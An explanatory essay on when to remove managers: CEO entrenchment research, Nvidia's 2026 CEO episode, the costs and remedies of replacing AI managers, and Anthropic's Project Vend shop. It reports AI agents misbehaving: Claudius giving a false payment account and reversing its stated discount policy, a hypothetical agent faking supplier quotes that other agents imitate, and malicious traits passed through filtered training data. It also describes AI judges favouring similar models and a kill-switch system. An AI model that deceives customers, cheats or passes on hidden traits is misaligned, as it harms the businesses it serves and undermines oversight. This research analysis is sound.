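A more recent estimate supports Taylor's conclusion that boards dismiss far fewer CEOs than would be efficient. It comes from Lyman's *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, which used data on 3,627 North American companies up to 2019. In this model, entrenchment also raises pay, because a board that can't credibly threaten dismissal has to motivate its CEO with money. Without entrenchment, average CEO pay would be 9.1% lower. Most of the extra money goes to the most able CEOs, who get about $907,000 more a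 year, compared with $45,000 for the weakest.

Lyman estimates that a very good CEO (95th percentile) is worth $155 million a year more to a median-sized company than a very bad one (5th percentile). If quality is spread evenly around the average, replacing a very bad CEO with an average one gains about $77 million a year, which would repay Remesal's estimated $64 million cost of removal in ten months. The two studies use different models and samples, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that cost alone can't justify keeping a CEO whom the board knows to be that bad. Boards struggle to know this, however, and Lyman estimates that after 15 years a board would still have about 40% of its initial uncertainty about a CEO's quality.

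Directors' formal independence also made little difference in Lyman's estimates. One reason may be that a formally independent director can still owe their seat to the CEO.

Taylor's results suggest that boards should not all be treated alike. Among the larger half of the S&P 500, estimated entrenchment was close to zero and even slightly negative, which means those boards were, if anything, a little too ready to dismiss their CEOs. Taylor thinks directors of famous companies may care more about their reputations. *Fortune* gives another reason, which is that CEOs at the very largest companies differ less in performance, so replacing one brings a smaller gain. Entrenchment was also lower after 1990 than before.

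Some entrenchment may also be justified. Taylor notes that shareholders might accept a friendly board to attract a talented CEO who has other offers. A dismissed CEO who finds another company to run typically gets one that is 90% smaller, so a 13% yearly risk of dismissal might deter good candidates. The 3% gain does not account for this possible effect.

Together, the estimates are fair evidence that many boards wait longer to dismiss a chief executive than shareholders would like. They don't show that favouritism accounts for all of Taylor's $1 billion, or for three-quarters of the perceived cost at any one company.

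### A founder's exit at Nvidia

The average cost of removing a chief executive is a poor guide for a company that investors identify with one person. On 8 November 2026 the board of the chipmaker Nvidia opened an independent investigation after reports that its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned with immediate effect. It gave no reason and made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim CEO.

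The resignation followed reports about Huang's conduct and had nothing to do with results. The company published strong quarterly figures a few days later. On 17 November the chair said that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. On 23 November Nvidia announced that the board had unanimously reinstated Huang because it was satisfied with Huang's "candor and ability to lead", and that the investigation would continue.

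Nvidia's shares had been falling since October, before the news of Jensen Huang's resignation broke, because investors were worried about AI companies in general. They dropped 13% in early trading on 12 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) reported that they lost 12.75% over the five trading days to 13 November, while the main American indices rose. By 20 November they were down more than 29% from the end of October.

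The clearest measurement comes from the day Huang returned, when Nvidia's shares rose 31.5%, their largest one-day gain since 2003 (Xinhua, *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns*, 2026). The rise took the company's value from roughly $3 trillion to $4 trillion, according to Hong's *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (*Fortune*, 2026).

The $945 billion figure is probably too high as a price for one person. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 6.5% the same day, and subtracting that leaves about $750 billion, though this may subtract too much, since Nvidia's own rise helped to lift the index. The board also said in the same announcement that it had heard from senior government officials and was confident there was no risk to national security. Some of the rise must have been relief about that. Even a tenth of the $945 billion would be about three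 hundred times the $300 million that Taylor's figures give as the real cost of a change at a large company.

Most of the loss doesn't belong under c, because severance and recruiters don't cost hundreds of billions. Investors seem to have expected lower profits for years under anybody else, so g was negative. On results alone, shareholders would have wanted to keep Huang even if replacing him had been free. A board that removes a CEO over conduct isn't deciding on results, so it can use the rule only to estimate what the removal will cost.

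A board can reduce some of the harm of a dismissal by planning the succession in advance. Nvidia had an interim chief ready but was only beginning its search for a permanent one. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Hwang (2018) found in *Changing of the Guards* that American companies with succession plans faced less uncertainty when the CEO changed, and that planning made the change cheaper. Companies that plan ahead may also be better run in other ways, but some of the harm boards fear from a dismissal seems to be real and avoidable.

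### What it costs to replace an AI manager

Suppose the hotel group has an AI manager, and a newer model would add the same $25 million a year. The owner could switch in an afternoon without paying severance, but switching would still have some cost.

The owner first has to redo the instructions, because people write them by trial and error around one model's habits. If the old manager ignored an instruction to keep stocks low until someone repeated it in capitals, the new one may follow the capitalized version too strictly and run out of towels. The owner also has to check the manager's connections to other software, because a booking system that accepted the old manager's commands may reject slightly different ones. In CEO-Bench, two leading models did worse when the researchers changed only the program that connected them to the simulated company.

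An AI manager's memory is usually a set of files outside the model, so a new model can read it. This gives the owner an advantage over a board whose CEO leaves with 20 years of knowledge. But the new model may not fully understand the files. For example, the old manager may have understood its note "usual discount for the Tuesday group" because it could also look up old emails, and the new model may need those emails too. If the memory is in a supplier's own format, an owner who changes supplier may have to leave it behind.

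New errors in work that used to succeed are harder to predict. Suppose the old manager handles 95 of the group's 100 routine jobs correctly and the new one handles 97. The group may still lose more than before until someone finds the three jobs the new manager gets wrong, because the staff already know the old manager's five weak spots and check them every day. An owner can look for the new errors by replaying old jobs, but only those that somebody recorded.

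Staff and customers also get used to a particular version of an AI manager. A receptionist learns how to word requests so that it approves them, and regular guests come to like its manner.

Suppose all of this costs $2 million: $600,000 for rewriting and testing, $200,000 for running both managers together for a month, $1 million for mistakes made before the staff catch them, and $200,000 for training the staff. The hotel group's three cases then work out as follows.

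| | Cost of the change | Gain over six years | Result of removal | Smallest yearly gain that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO, as the directors see it | $200 million | $150 million | −$50 million | $33.3 million |
| CEO, as the shareholders see it | $50 million | $150 million | +$100 million | $8.3 million |
| AI manager | $2 million | $150 million | +$148 million | $0.33 million |

With these invented figures, the owner of the AI manager can act on a gain one hundredth the size of the gain directors would require. Most of that advantage comes from having no directors to persuade. Switching the AI costs one twenty-fifth of the real cost of dismissing a CEO. No study has yet measured switching costs across many businesses with AI managers.

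### When the supplier makes the decision

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and on the same day took GPT-4o, a model from the previous year, off the menu of its chatbot, ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their working routines around the old model, and others had come to treat it as a friend and found the new one cold. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying users could have GPT-4o back, and within a week it had returned. (OpenAI had rolled back a faulty update to the same model that April.)

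Altman had promised plenty of notice before any later retirement of GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later, and this time it did. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

These were mostly individuals using a chatbot, and on both dates OpenAI kept the standard GPT-4o available to firms that had built it into their own software. But the episode shows that people can be attached enough to a version of a model to make a supplier reverse its decision, at least for a while. It also shows that the supplier decides, since users got their model back because OpenAI agreed to offer it and lost it when OpenAI stopped.

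Business customers are usually told in advance when a model will be retired. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In August 2025 it gave about two and a half months' notice that it would retire Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose newer version was then less than ten months old. Anthropic has since promised to preserve the files of its released models for as long as the company exists, but businesses can't use a model that is only in storage.

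A model's retirement date changes the calculation. Suppose the supplier will withdraw the hotel group's present model in four months. The owner will have to pay the $2 million then, so paying it now costs almost nothing extra, and four months of a better manager are worth about $8 million. But if the only available replacement would earn the group $5 million a year less, the owner must pay $2 million to become worse off, and no decision rule can prevent this because the withdrawal forces the switch. A company can also lose a good CEO to illness or a rival, but withdrawing a model can take the same manager from many companies on the same day.

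The short lives of AI models also reduce T. A gain of $1.5 million a year would more than repay the $2 million cost over six years, but not if the supplier retires the new model after one year.

Owners can partly protect themselves against a supplier changing or withdrawing a model. Suppliers often let them choose a name fixed to a dated version instead of one that always points to the latest, which may give them a new manager overnight without their having decided anything. Owners can also download an open model, which no supplier can take back, if they are willing to run it themselves and give up whatever the best closed models do better. And they can keep a second supplier's model tested and ready, much as a board keeps a succession plan.

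### The danger of cheap removal

A board that believes a change of chief executive costs $200 million will make few hasty dismissals, but an owner who can switch managers for $2 million lacks that protection against haste.

Suppose a hotel group's owner can choose between two equally good AI managers. The owner reviews the results each month and switches whenever the current manager has done worse than average. Luck alone will put the current manager below average in about half of all months, so the owner will switch about six times a year, spend about $12 million on switching, and gain nothing. Each manager will stay for about two months at a time, so the owner won't have a long enough record to notice that they are equally good.

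The rule doesn't recommend this, because g is the expected gain after allowing for luck. Say that AI managers typically differ from the average by $5 million a year, and that luck typically moves a year's profit by $20 million. In a single month, luck then moves profit by nearly $6 million. A manager that falls $5 million short in one month seems to be losing $60 million a year. But the weight formula for judging a CEO gives one month's result a weight of only about 0.005:

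25 ÷ (25 + 4,800) ≈ 0.005

The 25 is 5 squared. Multiplying one month's result by 12 to get a yearly figure also multiplies the luck in it, so the variance is 4,800. The owner should therefore expect to gain about $0.3 million a year from a successor, or about $1.9 million over six years, which is slightly less than the switch costs.

A shortfall of $20 million over a whole year is better evidence. It gets a weight of about 0.06, which makes the expected gain $1.2 million a year, or about $7 million over six years. That is enough to justify a switch that costs $2 million, but far too little to justify one that costs $50 million. So an owner with an AI manager should act sooner than a board would, but not after every bad month. A side-by-side test can greatly strengthen or weaken the case for switching before any money is at stake.

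If replacing a manager had no downside, replacing everyone with below-average results would still help a little, because those managers are worse on average than the ones with good results, even though many were merely unlucky. Owners go wrong when they overlook downsides that never appear on a bill, such as new errors and confused staff, and take the latest results at face value.

Projects that pay off late cause a different mistake. Suppose the manager spends $10 million in its first year on refitting old rooms, which will bring in an extra $6 million in each of the next five years, for an overall gain of $20 million. At the end of the first year, the manager is $10 million behind where it would have been without the refit, and an impatient owner replaces it. The successor collects the first $6 million in the second year. Profits are now $16 million higher than the year before, so the owner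 concludes that the switch was a success and replaces the next manager that proposes a refit. Years of results would not correct this mistake, because they appear to show that replacing the manager raised profits.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can Shareholders Be Wrong?* describes an early version of the study by Fisman and colleagues, which covered 728 changes of CEO at 436 large American companies. Fisman warned that shareholders may be too quick to blame the CEO for a short-term stumble. The study later found that boards with some protection from shareholders made better dismissals, which suggests that making CEOs slightly harder to remove can be useful.

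An owner who deals directly with an AI manager has no board to slow a dismissal, but can build in some delay by fixing review dates in advance, a quarter or a year apart, with an emergency stop for fraud or runaway spending. At each review, the owner should list what the manager has spent on unfinished projects and judge those projects by their plans, as Taylor's boards do with their additional signal. If the owner still decides to switch, the successor should get the list, with a note of which later profits should be credited to the old manager.

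## Choosing the remedy and checking the successor

On average, a company's results improve after it dismisses its CEO, but some of the improvement would have come anyway. Boards tend to dismiss CEOs after bad years, which are partly due to bad luck that rarely continues.

After a bad year, the bakery chain's board replaces the CEO with someone who has the same 80% chance of a good year. Profit rises by $8 million on average, but it would have done so without the replacement. At the ferry line, the new CEO has a 60% chance of a good year, so profit is on average $6 million higher than in the bad year. The old CEO had a 50% chance, so $5 million of that increase would have come anyway.

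To measure what a successor adds, researchers therefore need to know how companies with equally poor results recovered. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002), a draft of an article published in 2004, studied 1,344 CEO changes at large American companies between 1971 and 1994 and classified 16% of them as forced. It measured performance by operating income as a percentage of assets, comparing the year before the change with the third year after it.

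They made the comparison in three ways. One used the raw figures, and another subtracted the industry's median. The last subtracted the median of companies, usually in the same industry, whose performance in the year before the change had been within 10% of the company's own. Those companies had presumably had similar luck, so subtracting their recovery should leave only the change in the quality of management. After forced turnovers, the results were:

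| Change in operating return on assets | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |
| Compared with the industry | +1.1 points | +0.5 points |
| Compared with equally poor performers | +1.3 points | about 0 |

Huson and colleagues conclude from the average in the last row that new CEOs tend to be better. They reject what they call the scapegoat hypothesis, in which managers are all alike and boards fire the unlucky ones to keep the others working, as at the bakery chain. But the median is about zero, so roughly half of the companies did no better than others that started from the same poor results. Large gains at some of the rest produced the average.

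Even the average may be too favourable. The sample had 217 forced turnovers, but the last row covers only 118. Huson and colleagues left out every case in which the new CEO went before the end of the third year, so a board that chose badly and soon had to dismiss again doesn't count against the average. (Other cases dropped out because the company had disappeared or its accounts were incomplete.)

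Voluntary departures also brought an average gain of 0.9 points relative to equally poor performers, and Huson and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two groups. If boards were good at picking out weak CEOs, we would expect a clearer gap. However, Jenter and Lewellen showed that many supposedly voluntary departures result from poor performance, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

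Boards often look for an outsider after dismissing a CEO. The published article, *Managerial succession and firm performance* (2004), reports that across all CEO changes, performance improved more when the successor came from outside. That may not hold after dismissals. In the draft, companies that had forced out a CEO gained more relative to equally poor performers with an insider (1.6 points) than with an outsider (1.1 points), but chance could easily explain the difference.

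### What fired investment managers did next

Nobody can see how a dismissed CEO would have run the company over the next three years. But an investment firm that loses one pension fund as a client goes on investing for others, and its returns stay on record. Goyal and Wahal (2008) used this in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, which followed about 3,400 plan sponsors from 1994 to 2003. (Plan sponsors are the companies, unions, public bodies and foundations that set up pension funds and endowments.)

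LeCompte, in *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers*, summarises a 2006 draft by Goyal and Wahal that covered 8,204 hirings and 910 firings. Managers of American shares had beaten their benchmarks by a total of 12.0% in the three years before sponsors hired them, but by only 0.7% in the three years afterwards. Managers whom sponsors had fired for poor returns went on to beat their benchmarks by 4.3%. In the 660 cases where Goyal and Wahal could match a firing with the hiring that replaced it, sponsors would on average have earned more by keeping the old manager, even before the cost of moving the money, which LeCompte puts at perhaps 1% to 2%.

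The magazine Institutional Investor gives slightly different figures, with fired managers 3.3 points ahead of their benchmarks after three years and newly hired ones 1 point ahead. The published article is more cautious than either account, concluding that sponsors would have done about as well if they had kept the managers they fired. Even on that reading, sponsors paid to switch managers without improving their returns.

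The formula for judging a CEO helps to explain this. Sponsors hired these managers for their 12.0% lead, but only about 6% of that lead remained afterwards, so sponsors should have given past returns a weight of roughly 0.06. Past returns were more informative for managers of international shares, who had been 15.5% ahead before sponsors hired them and were 9.8% ahead afterwards, which implies a weight of about 0.63. Sponsors had even weaker evidence for their firing decisions. According to LeCompte, the underperformance that led to a firing was generally too small to distinguish from bad luck.

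In a later paper, *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2023) compared the managers that sponsors hired with others they could have hired. For each of 5,245 decisions by 1,336 American sponsors between 2002 and 2017, they listed the other managers who offered the same investment style in the same region and year. Over the next three years, the chosen managers earned 0.93% less than those on the list. Public pension systems accounted for the whole shortfall, and the other sponsors did about as well as if they had chosen at random from the list. Personal connections between a manager's staff and a sponsor's raised the manager's chance of being hired by about 18% but did not improve returns.

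Boards should still dismiss a CEO in some cases, because one who runs a factory badly may go on doing so for years. By contrast, skill is unusually hard to detect in investors' results because investors compete away easy profits quickly. But boards share the sponsors' main difficulty, which is that a successor with an excellent record elsewhere may owe much of it to luck.

### Five remedies for an AI manager

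A board's main remedy for a bad CEO is to replace them, but an owner with an AI manager has at least five remedies. The table lists them roughly in order of how much of the manager they change.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who can do it | How to undo it | Sign that it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | The manager's access to money, email and software | Owner | Restore the access | Harm is growing faster than anyone can find the cause |
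| Change instructions or tools | The text, data and software around the model | Owner or platform | Restore the saved version | The model decides well once it has the missing fact or rule |
| Rollback | The version of the model or its settings | Owner, if the supplier still offers the old version | Return to the newer version | The fault began with an update, and the old version handles the same cases well |
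| Retraining | The model's behaviour, in every copy of the new version | Supplier, or an owner with an open model | Return to the saved earlier version | The fault survives new instructions and appears in unrelated tasks |
| Switch to another model | The whole trained network | Owner, from the models on offer | Switch back while the old one is available | Another model handles the same cases well in the same set-up |

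OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and the company gives the same figure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. Whenever a job needs more output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses if someone has stopped it. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are stored temporarily. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

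That 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's own research jobs. OpenAI has separate arrangements for the services it sells, so a shop that rents a model can't count on the same speed from its supplier. It's simpler for the shop to cancel the manager's bank card and passwords. The 35 seconds also start only when somebody decides to intervene, and a manager may overpay for stock for weeks before anybody does. Stopping the manager then won't cancel the goods already on their way or the refunds it has promised.

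An owner who stops a manager still has to find out what to repair. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, worked on the model's behaviour, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. A shop owner can do something similar by saving the manager's records at the moment of the mistake, before changing anything.

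After the model at the Stockholm café ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, the owner could replay that morning with the previous glove order added to the model's input. If the model now orders a sensible number, the café needs better order records. If it still orders thousands, the owner can give the same records to another model. If that model does well, the owner has a reason to switch. If every model orders thousands, the instructions or the ordering software are probably at fault.

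Rollback is most useful when a fault has a clear starting date, as when OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025. But returning to the earlier model does not restore its earlier notes. If the faulty version wrote "always order gloves in thousands" in its notes, the restored version will read that instruction, so the owner may have to restore an earlier copy of the notes as well.

Retraining can correct habits that instructions don't seem to change, but an owner who relies on a supplier has little influence over how the model is retrained. The supplier trains the model for all its customers, and a version that bargains harder for a hotel group may be too blunt for a counselling service. A retrained model will probably differ in other ways too, so the owner should test it as carefully as a model from another company.

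### How Anthropic's office shop became profitable

Anthropic used several of these remedies on Claudius, the AI agent that ran its office shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers about a month in 2025, when Claudius ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money in several ways. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

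Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When an employee pointed out that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

These faults probably need different remedies. Claudius priced the cubes without cost information, so a stock list with purchase prices might have been enough. It already had the relevant fact about the discounts and had stated the right policy, so more information would probably not have helped. Checkout software that rejected discount codes would have enforced that policy.

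Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), published that December, describes what the company and Andon Labs changed:

- They moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.
- They gave it customer records, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and links through which customers could pay in advance.
- They made it follow procedures, such as researching the price and delivery time before quoting either.
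- They added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions.
- They gave clothing and other branded goods to a separate agent.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business recovered from heavy losses in April and May 2025 and made steady weekly profits from October.

The evidence that Seymour Cash deserves some of the credit is mixed. After the AI chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It also approved Claudius's requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them, although it refused more than a hundred.

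The shop could have lost money by giving fewer discounts but more refunds. Suppose it used to give 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 a month. Cutting the discounts to 20 would save $160, but raising the refunds to 30 would cost $200. An owner who counted only discounts would think the problem was nearly solved, even though the shop was $40 a month worse off. Anthropic published how the numbers of discounts and refunds changed but not the dollar amounts, so the real effect could have been a gain or a loss.

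Anthropic judged the procedures to be among the most useful changes. It thought the AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, had not helped much and might have made things worse, partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence", until the operators gave them firmer instructions.

Both judgements are plausible, but they come from observing the shop, and too much else changed in the same months to confirm them. Anthropic says that better instructions also helped reduce discounts, and that its staff had begun to tire of asking for them. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to sell metal cubes at a profit. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, just before the run of steady profits began, so the newer model may explain much of the improvement.

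### A test that could have separated the remedies

Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try both the old set-up and the new one. Comparing the two could show whether the new one was harder to cheat, but the company would have had to vary the new set-up's parts separately to learn which of them helped.

A factorial design can measure the average effect of each of four changes: the newer model, the tools, the procedures and the AI chief executive. Each change can be present or absent, which gives 16 possible set-ups. We run each set-up five times in a simulated shop, with the same customers, some of whom haggle. Of the 80 runs, 40 have an AI chief executive, and its average effect is the average result of those 40 minus the average of the other 40. The same 80 runs also give the effects of the other three changes. If each run simulates a year and costs $104, the fee for GPT-6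 Sol on Vending-Bench 2, the experiment would cost about $8,300.

It might seem simpler to make one change at a time and keep whatever works. That can mislead when one remedy depends on another. Here are some invented weekly profits:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures | −$50 | −$30 |
| Procedures | −$40 | +$60 |

A rule to check an item's cost is of little use if the agent can't look the cost up. Adding the procedures gains an owner $90 a week if the agent already has the tools but only $10 if it doesn't, so an owner who tries the procedures first may drop them. With all four cells filled in, we can see that the two changes work better together.

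The score should be profit after refunds, credits and free goods, so that a set-up can't raise its score by moving losses from one heading to another. The owner should record any lies or broken rules separately, since they may not show up in the profit figure.

No simulation will include everything that real customers try, so the owner would want to check the result in a real shop. Anthropic had machines in San Francisco, New York and London by the end of 2025. It could have introduced the changes in a different order in each city, a few weeks apart. Three cities are too few for a firm conclusion, but if profits had jumped in each city just after Anthropic introduced the procedures there, at three different times, the case for procedures would be much stronger.

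### How different is a new AI manager?

An Anthropic employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both Claudius and Seymour Cash liked the idea. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A supervisor that runs on the same model as the manager is likely to overlook the same things.

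A model from another company should do better, but perhaps not by as much as an owner would hope. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made very similar mistakes even when they came from different developers.

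Some of this agreement must come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer will mislead most models (and most people). The cause matters less to an owner than the result. Suppose the old manager and its successor each mishandle 10 jobs in 100. If their errors are unrelated, the successor will get about nine of the old manager's ten failures right. If they share half their errors, it will get only five right. The same numbers apply if the owner keeps the old manager and uses the other model to check its work.

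Test questions bear little resemblance to running a shop, and models from different suppliers can manage very differently. In Andon Labs' trial with real businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra spent almost nothing, while Claude Fable 5.2 advertised freely. But two models with such different spending habits could both lack information about the onion law. An owner should therefore test candidates on the cases the old manager got wrong, as well as on overall profit.

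The owner should also be careful about using an AI system to evaluate candidates. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for those models' capability. If the old manager helps to choose its successor, it may favour a candidate that shares its weaknesses.

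### Faults that pass to the successor

An owner with an open model may want to retrain it on the business's own records. Suppose an AI manager has run a wholesaler mostly well for a year but sometimes lies to customers. The owner collects its best emails and orders, removes every message that contains a lie, and trains a fresh copy of the same open model on the rest. It seems reasonable to expect an honest successor with the old manager's skill.

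Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists never mentioned an animal.

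Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues took lists from a model that earlier training had made malicious and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the filtered lists gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on lists from normal models.

The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point. Lists from one family of models generally did not pass the trait to a model from another family. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If two models start out identical, a small enough step of training the second on the first one's output, whatever the subject, will not move it away from the first one's behaviour. So the wholesaler would be safer retraining a model from another family. That would not remove mistakes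 that both families make, and the new model could still learn bad habits from any lies the owner failed to remove from the records. It is also uncertain how strong the effect would be with a year of varied business records instead of thousands of lists made for an experiment.

A successor might also pick up a fault without retraining, because an AI agent reads what its colleagues write and may imitate it. Claudius and Seymour Cash may have encouraged each other in this way during the nights they spent talking about "eternal transcendence".

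Suppose a business has ten AI agents and discovers that the purchasing agent has been faking supplier quotes. If the other nine have seen those quotes accepted, some may now be willing to cheat too. Replacing only the purchasing agent would put an honest newcomer among colleagues who could teach it to cheat. The owner would do better to stop the whole team, check every agent's recent work, and restart all ten without the messages and notes that show the cheating.

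This is another reason to test the successor both alone and with the agents it will work with. A model that behaves well in a side-by-side test may behave worse in its first week of work, and the owner needs to know whether the model or the team is the cause.

### Keeping the old manager for comparison

Pension sponsors could have learned from the later returns of the managers they fired. An owner replacing an AI manager can get a similar comparison by leaving the old manager a small part of the business. Suppose a vending company gives a randomly chosen 90% of its machines to a new manager and leaves the rest with the old one. Over the next quarter, profit rises by 15% on the new manager's machines and 12% on the old manager's. The new manager accounts for about 3 points of the 15% gain, and the other 12 probably came from better weather or the end of whatever had made the previous quarter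 so bad.

A company with only one shop can't divide it between two managers, but it can let the old manager go on making decisions that nobody carries out. Each morning the owner gives both managers the same stock list and messages, and acts only on the new one's orders. When the two disagree, someone who hasn't been told which manager gave which order judges which is better. Suppose the new manager wins 20 of 30 disagreements in the first month. Two equally good managers would produce a split at least that uneven about one month in ten, so the owner should continue the comparison for longer before deciding.

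The owner has to finish this comparison while the old model is still available. If the supplier will withdraw it in four months, the owner has that long to discover that the switch was a mistake and reverse it.

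## Whether the prospect of removal changes behaviour

Replacing or retraining a manager can only improve the results that come afterwards. The bakery chain's owners gained $4 million a year from the threat of dismissal alone. For this sanction effect to happen, the manager has to foresee removal, prefer to avoid it, and be able to make it less likely by acting differently. A manager who meets all three conditions will work hard if

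cost of the extra effort < fall in the chance of removal × loss from removal

At the bakery chain, hard work cuts the chance of a bad year from 60% to 20%. If a bad year leads to dismissal, and dismissal would cost the CEO $4 million, the threat makes hard work worth $1.6 million to them (40% of $4 million). They will work hard unless they value coasting more than that. The threat gives no incentive to a CEO who has never heard of the policy, who was about to retire and so would lose nothing, or whose results depend entirely on the weather.

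### What dismissal costs a chief executive

CEOs know that boards can dismiss them, and they have good reason to avoid it. Kasper Meisner Nielsen of Copenhagen Business School (CBS) used Danish tax records to follow chief executives after more than 500 CEO changes at listed companies between 1990 and 2021, about half of them dismissals. According to CBS's *What it costs being dismissed as CEO*, dismissed CEOs' incomes fell by an average of 40% over the next five years, compared with 5 to 6% for ordinary employees who lose their jobs. Fewer than one in five got back to their old pay. According to a CBS summary of the study, the loss was larger for CEOs whose companies had done badly.

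American CEOs seem to fare no better. In an earlier draft of *The Executive Turnover Risk Premium* (2014), Peters and Wagner counted 639 CEOs fired from companies in the S&P 1500, an index of about 1,500 American companies. Only 11 of them later ran another company in the index, on average four years after their dismissal. Severance made up for little of this loss, since the median contract promised about half a year's pay.

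The median CEO in the draft earned $2.2 million a year, and losing 40% of that for five years comes to $4.4 million. Jenter and Lewellen found that CEOs in the worst-performing tenth of companies were about 11 percentage points more likely to leave in a given year than those in the best tenth. So a CEO who let a company fall from the best tenth to the worst would lose very roughly $480,000 a year in expected income, or just over a fifth of their pay. This estimate combines Danish losses with American pay and leaves out embarrassment, which may matter more to some CEOs than the money. The threat of removal is a real incentive, but a CEO with a large shareholding could easily lose more from the fall in the share price.

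If CEOs dislike the risk of dismissal, companies where that risk is higher should have to pay them more. Comparing pay with dismissals directly is a poor test of this, because a weak CEO may have both low pay and a high risk of dismissal. Peters and Wagner therefore used differences in volatility between industries, which no single CEO causes. Boards in volatile industries dismiss more CEOs, perhaps because the skills a company needs change more often there. Peters and Wagner predicted each CEO's risk of dismissal from the industry's volatility, then checked whether the predicted risk went with higher pay, after allowing for company size, performance, and the CEO's age and tenure.

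CEOs who faced a higher risk of dismissal were paid more. In Peters and Wagner's published article, each extra percentage point of yearly dismissal risk was associated with about 7% more pay, measured by what the package is worth to the CEO. Their draft had estimated about 10%, or $220,000 for the median CEO, measured by the package's market value. Volatile industries may also need abler CEOs, which would raise pay for another reason, and Peters and Wagner could only partly control for that. But the pattern is the opposite of what simple entrenchment predicts, which is that powerful CEOs set their own terms and get both higher pay and safer jobs.

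The pay premium for dismissal risk is good evidence that CEOs want to avoid dismissal. It doesn't show that they work harder, because the risk Peters and Wagner measured comes from conditions that a CEO can't control. A board that dismisses CEOs for industry slumps may therefore have to pay them more without getting any extra effort.

The premium also weakens the case for raising the dismissal rate from 2% of CEOs a year to 13%, the rate Taylor estimates for boards without entrenchment. At $220,000 per percentage point of dismissal risk, the extra 11 points would cost $2.4 million a year, roughly doubling the median CEO's pay. That probably overstates the cost, because each further point adds less than the one before in Peters and Wagner's calculations. But Taylor estimates a one-time gain of only 3% of shareholder value, and higher pay could use up a good part of it.

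### How a threat can distort decisions

CEOs can also protect their jobs in ways that owners would not like. Nielsen points out that they may take less risk. This is plausible, but his study measured what CEOs lose from dismissal, not how much risk they take.

Suppose a CEO has to choose between two plans. The cautious plan is certain to earn the company $8 million. The bold plan has a 70% chance of earning $20 million and a 30% chance of losing $10 million, so it earns $11 million on average. The CEO gets a bonus of 5% of any profit, so the bold plan pays the CEO $300,000 more on average. But the board will dismiss the CEO after a loss, and dismissal would cost the CEO $4.4 million. A 30% chance of dismissal therefore costs the CEO about $1.3 million on average, which is more than the extra bonus. The CEO picks the cautious plan, and the owners give up $3 million on average.

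The same threat can make a CEO reckless once the job is nearly lost. If the board will dismiss the CEO unless profit reaches $15 million, the cautious plan, which cannot earn that much, guarantees dismissal. The CEO may prefer a plan with a 20% chance of earning $20 million and an 80% chance of losing $10 million, even though it loses the owners $4 million on average.

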